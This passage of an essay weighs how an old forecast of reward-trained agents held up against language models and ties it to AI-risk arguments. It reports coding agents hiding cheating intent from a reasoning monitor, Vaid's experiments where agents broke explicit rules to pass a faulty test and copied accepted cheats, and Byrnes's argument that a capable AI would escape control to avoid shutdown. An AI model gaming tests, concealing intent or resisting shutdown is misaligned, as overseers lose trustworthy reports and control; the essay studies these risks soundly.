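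That change would weaken the claim about simulations, because experience on the job comes from real settings. Robots trained mainly in simulators or generated worlds would strengthen it. The claim about starting from scratch is the least likely to prove correct. An agent like the one Silver's company plans, or an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects researchers to find, would have to overtake pretrained systems that are already far ahead and still improving.

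Any current score is provisional, and it is reasonable to withhold a final one until a system meets the higher standard. But a forecast without a date can never fail if its defenders can raise the standard each time a pretrained system meets it. Anyone who says that today's agents are not general enough should therefore specify now what a system would have to do to qualify. One candidate is learning an unfamiliar job over several months without losing other skills.

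### Did the expected agent survive by absorbing pretraining?

A defender of the forecast can argue that the agent it described did arrive, with pretraining added. The plan was to turn the digital world into environments and train agents in them with RL, and developers now do that. Shunyu Yao gives this defence some support in *The Second Half*, writing that once language models supplied the missing prior knowledge, "RL finally works".

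The same facts also fit the opposite story, that the language model survived by taking in RL. The SIMA Team describes its work along these lines in *SIMA 2*, where it starts from foundation models, which it calls passive and disembodied, and aims to add the ability to act. Lambert likewise thinks that LeCun's cake analogy, in which prediction is the bulk of the cake and RL is the cherry, now describes language models completely, though he allows that RL may take more than a small share of the computing power for agents.

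One way to choose between the explanations is to remove each ingredient and see what the agent can no longer do. In OpenAI's Minecraft experiments, agents needed both ingredients to find diamonds, so each seems to deserve all the credit. When two ingredients work only in combination, removing one at a time cannot show which contributed more.

Breadth comes mainly from pretraining, and much of the skill at hard, extended tasks comes from RL. A current agent without its RL would still have knowledge of law, chemistry and Minecraft and could write short programs, but it would be much worse at long or difficult jobs. Without pretraining, it would be more like AlphaZero or an XLand agent, which can excel in one kind of world but fail outside it. Since the forecast was about *general* AI, this gives more credit to the language model than to RL.

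SIMA 2's practice loop depends on pretraining in another way. The SIMA Team note that RL researchers had long avoided the questions of which goal an agent should pursue and how to measure its progress. Atari games come with a goal and a score, which open-ended worlds lack. Gemini models choose the tasks and score the attempts in the loop, so without pretraining SIMA 2 would have lacked instructions and rewards as well as prior knowledge.

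RL can also contribute to a model indirectly, through training data generated by another model. Lambert describes OpenThinker3-7B, which reached strong reasoning performance through supervised fine-tuning alone. Its developers trained it on step-by-step reasoning generated by QwQ-32B, which had been trained with RL. Gato had learned from its specialists in much the same way. A fair test would have to remove RL from the training of both the model and any models that generated its training data.

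The timing is further evidence, since researchers combined RL with language models years before the combination worked well. In 2019, Yao used fine-tuning and RL to train a GPT-2 agent to play text-based adventure games. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to others. According to Lambert, several sources suggest that RL for reasoning became practical only with pretrained models from about 2024 onwards. He also reports the MiMo project's finding that the share of mathematics and code in earlier training limits what RL can achieve. Better RL methods helped too, but these results suggest that the quality of the pretrained model was decisive.

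Yao also credits letting the agent think in words before it acts, which neither story mentions. In a text game with a monster and a locked chest, an agent that can only choose moves has to try them, but one that can first write "I need a weapon, and there may be one in the chest" can use what it knows from text to choose better. Yao argues that this is how knowledge from pretraining carries over to new tasks, even though writing the thought changes nothing in the game and so looks like a wasted move in classical RL theory.

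### Would anyone have accepted the defence in 2016?

A defence of the forecast made after the event is more convincing if the forecasters would have agreed to it beforehand, and some of the record suggests that they would have. OpenAI's Universe announcement recommended imitating people before starting RL. AlphaGo, the most famous agent of 2016, also began by imitating human games. Someone who expected general AI to follow AlphaGo's method, with far broader human data, would have come close to predicting today's agents. But in 2017 DeepMind trained a stronger Go player without human games, which made imitation look like a step that could later be dropped.

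But Silver's 2016 statement that agents would learn only from rewards and punishments rules out the defence. LeCun's rival forecast from the same year is even better evidence against it, because the two sides would have had little to disagree about if the older forecast had already allowed for an agent that got most of its knowledge by predicting human text.

The defence therefore works for the claim about agents, which never depended on how the agent got its knowledge, but it replaces the forecast about starting from scratch with a different one.

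The opposite forecast, that general AI would come from next-token prediction alone, has the same weakness, since it did not include RL. LeCun was also only partly right. He foresaw the importance of prediction, but he does not think language models will lead to human-level AI, and they have gone further than his view suggested.

### A numerical score

Nobody gave probabilities for the four claims in the 2010s, so a numerical score requires an invented forecaster. Suppose this person gave each claim an 80% chance. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

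$$B=(p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. With 80% confidence, this forecaster scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ on a true claim and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ on a false one. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every claim. If 80% were the right level of confidence, the average score over many claims would be $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64=0.16$.

Now add a rival who also gave the claim about agents 80%, but gave the other three only 20% each.

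| How one reads the claims | Which came true | Average for the older forecast | Average for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly | Agents | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Leniently, except for reward | Agents and simulations | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Leniently throughout | Agents, reward and simulations | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The middle row seems the fairest. Universe supports a broad reading of "simulations", but "chiefly from reward" has to mean more than "partly". On that reading, the older forecast did worse than assigning 50% every time would have. The result depends heavily on one word, though. In the bottom row, needing reward is enough to make the claim about reward true, and the older forecast beats its rival.

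Scoring the four claims as a package gives odd results. If the forecaster thought the claims were independent, the implied chance of all four coming true was $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The package is false in every row of the table, so the penalty is $0.41^2$, or about 0.17. That is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, although the same beliefs did badly when judged separately. The forecaster gets credit for doubting that all four claims would come true, and the score is the same whether one failed or three did.

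Many enthusiasts probably did not consider the claims independent. If someone gave the whole package 80% because its parts seemed to belong together, the penalty would be 0.64. A package score therefore mostly measures how closely the forecaster thought the claims were linked.

The two claims were linked to some extent. An agent that begins with human text has less left to learn from reward, so counting both failures partly counts the same mistake twice. Separate scores are still more useful because they show which part of the forecast failed.

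### Which arguments about AI risk depended on the forecast?

People worried about advanced AI long before deep learning, but in the 2010s they usually pictured the agent in the older forecast. Each of the four claims supports a different worry.

The claim about agents supports the fear that an AI will resist control. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argues that a capable AI that wants some outcome more than it wants to obey would naturally escape human control, since being shut down would prevent that outcome. He expects people to build such systems on purpose, because they will want AI that makes things happen. His argument doesn't require an agent to start from scratch, so it still applies to agents built on language models.

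If an AI learns mainly from reward, developers have to define a reward that captures what they want, and the AI may earn it in ways they did not intend. If it also starts from scratch, it has no human example to follow in situations the reward doesn't cover. An agent trained in simulation may also behave well in a test world and differently outside it. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* expresses doubt that anyone could convince a sufficiently capable AI that a simulated world was the real one.

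The success of language models led some people to think these dangers were smaller than they had seemed. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which both replies address. They argue that human values cannot be very complex, because children learn them within a few years, and that language models could already make moral judgments about complicated actions. In their view, an AI that learned morality early would want to stay moral as it became more powerful. They also argue that developers can adjust every weight in a network, control everything it observes, and repeat an experiment as often as they like, none of which is possible with a person.

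Around the same time, the idea also spread among people working on AI safety that a model trained only to predict text simulates agents but has no goal of its own. It can write a chess champion's side of a conversation or a beginner's, without having a goal of making either one win. Sutton criticizes language models because their predictions don't affect the text that comes next, but people worried about agents that pursue a goal regardless of the consequences found this reassuring.

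In reply to the optimists, *Some quick thoughts* grants that a capable AI would find human values easy to understand, but argues that this does not make them its goal. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points out that having access to a network's weights is very different from understanding what they do.

The safety researcher Sam Marks objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that an AI that begins with decent values may still learn to deceive its evaluators if the reward favours work that looks good to them over work that is good. This was a smaller concern when RL was a brief final stage, and Byrnes wrote in 2023 that most of a language model's inclinations came from pretraining. Since then, developers have applied far more RL, and during RL, unlike in pretraining, a model's outputs affect what it sees next and how it scores. The simulator argument therefore applies less well to current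 agents than to the models that inspired it.

RL may also matter more than the amount of knowledge it adds would suggest. Pretraining teaches a model millions of facts that have nothing to do with safety. A relatively small change in when the model stops trying, or in whether it follows a rule that blocks its task, could matter more than all of them.

### Reward hacking returns

Reward hacking is when an AI earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Cursor's coding model did this when it recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews evidence that reward hacking is hard to contain. In 2025, Bowen Baker, who had earlier led OpenAI's Minecraft work, and his colleagues penalised coding agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong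 training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Several other studies found that models that learned to cheat on some tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones.

Vaid, of Harvard Business School, wanted to know whether cheating also spreads from one agent to another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on five OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could be honest either by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping and reporting the problem.

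In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, which a program labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty. A follow-up traced the increase to one sentence explaining how the labels worked. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents working without it.

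Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When another AI reviewed the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them still cheated.

Cheating also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. Of the agents who had first seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheater and labelled nothing as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

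These results support the critics in one respect. Many of the agents broke an explicit rule to get a pass, even though they had a permitted way to stop. This is a mild case of pursuing a task too persistently, the kind of behaviour you would expect from training that rewards passing tests.

But the experiments do not show that RL caused it. The models' weights never changed, and nobody rewarded them during the study. Vaid offers two explanations, that agents treated an accepted cheat as permission and that it showed them code that worked. In both, the agents follow an example, which a model could learn to do from human text. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, before large-scale RL on automatically checked tasks became common. Models that learn from people may therefore pick up some of their bad habits along with their values, and Pope and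 Belrose's argument depends on the good ones dominating.

Other results support the optimists. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. It is a current model from a company that uses RL, so modern training does not inevitably produce heavy cheating. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain its behaviour, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

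Ordinary language could also steer the models that did cheat, whereas an agent trained from scratch on reward would not have understood it. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

Vaid used one OpenAI model for about 80% of the agents, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and tested only programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat at work. The comparisons between conditions are much stronger evidence, because Vaid often changed only a label or a sentence between them.

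### If the next AI learns differently

Evidence from language models is most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems trained in a similar way. Byrnes, who expects the most dangerous AI to learn more like a brain, therefore asked Pope and Belrose to agree to disavow their essay if powerful AI turned out to be trained very differently from language models. He conceded that many of their optimistic arguments would be plausible if it were trained in much the same way.

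Belrose replied under Byrnes's post that the arguments hold for almost any AI whose weights developers can adjust directly. Byrnes had objected that tests on a system that never stops learning soon go out of date because it keeps changing. Belrose answered that developers could let copies of such a system learn in different environments and watch what happened.

Belrose's argument is stronger on access than on values. Developers could inspect, copy and retest an agent trained from scratch, as they can with a language model, though continual learning could make the results less reliable. But such an agent would have no human writing to learn morality from. Byrnes has not become more optimistic as language models have improved. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that artificial superintelligence will be indifferent to whether people live or die unless someone invents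 a technique to prevent it.

Silver's company plans to train its agents without human data, so they would have to learn from rewards and experience much of what language models learn from text. *Some quick thoughts* says that nobody knows how to specify a goal that a superintelligent system could safely pursue. That problem would be harder to avoid if the claim about starting from scratch came true after all.
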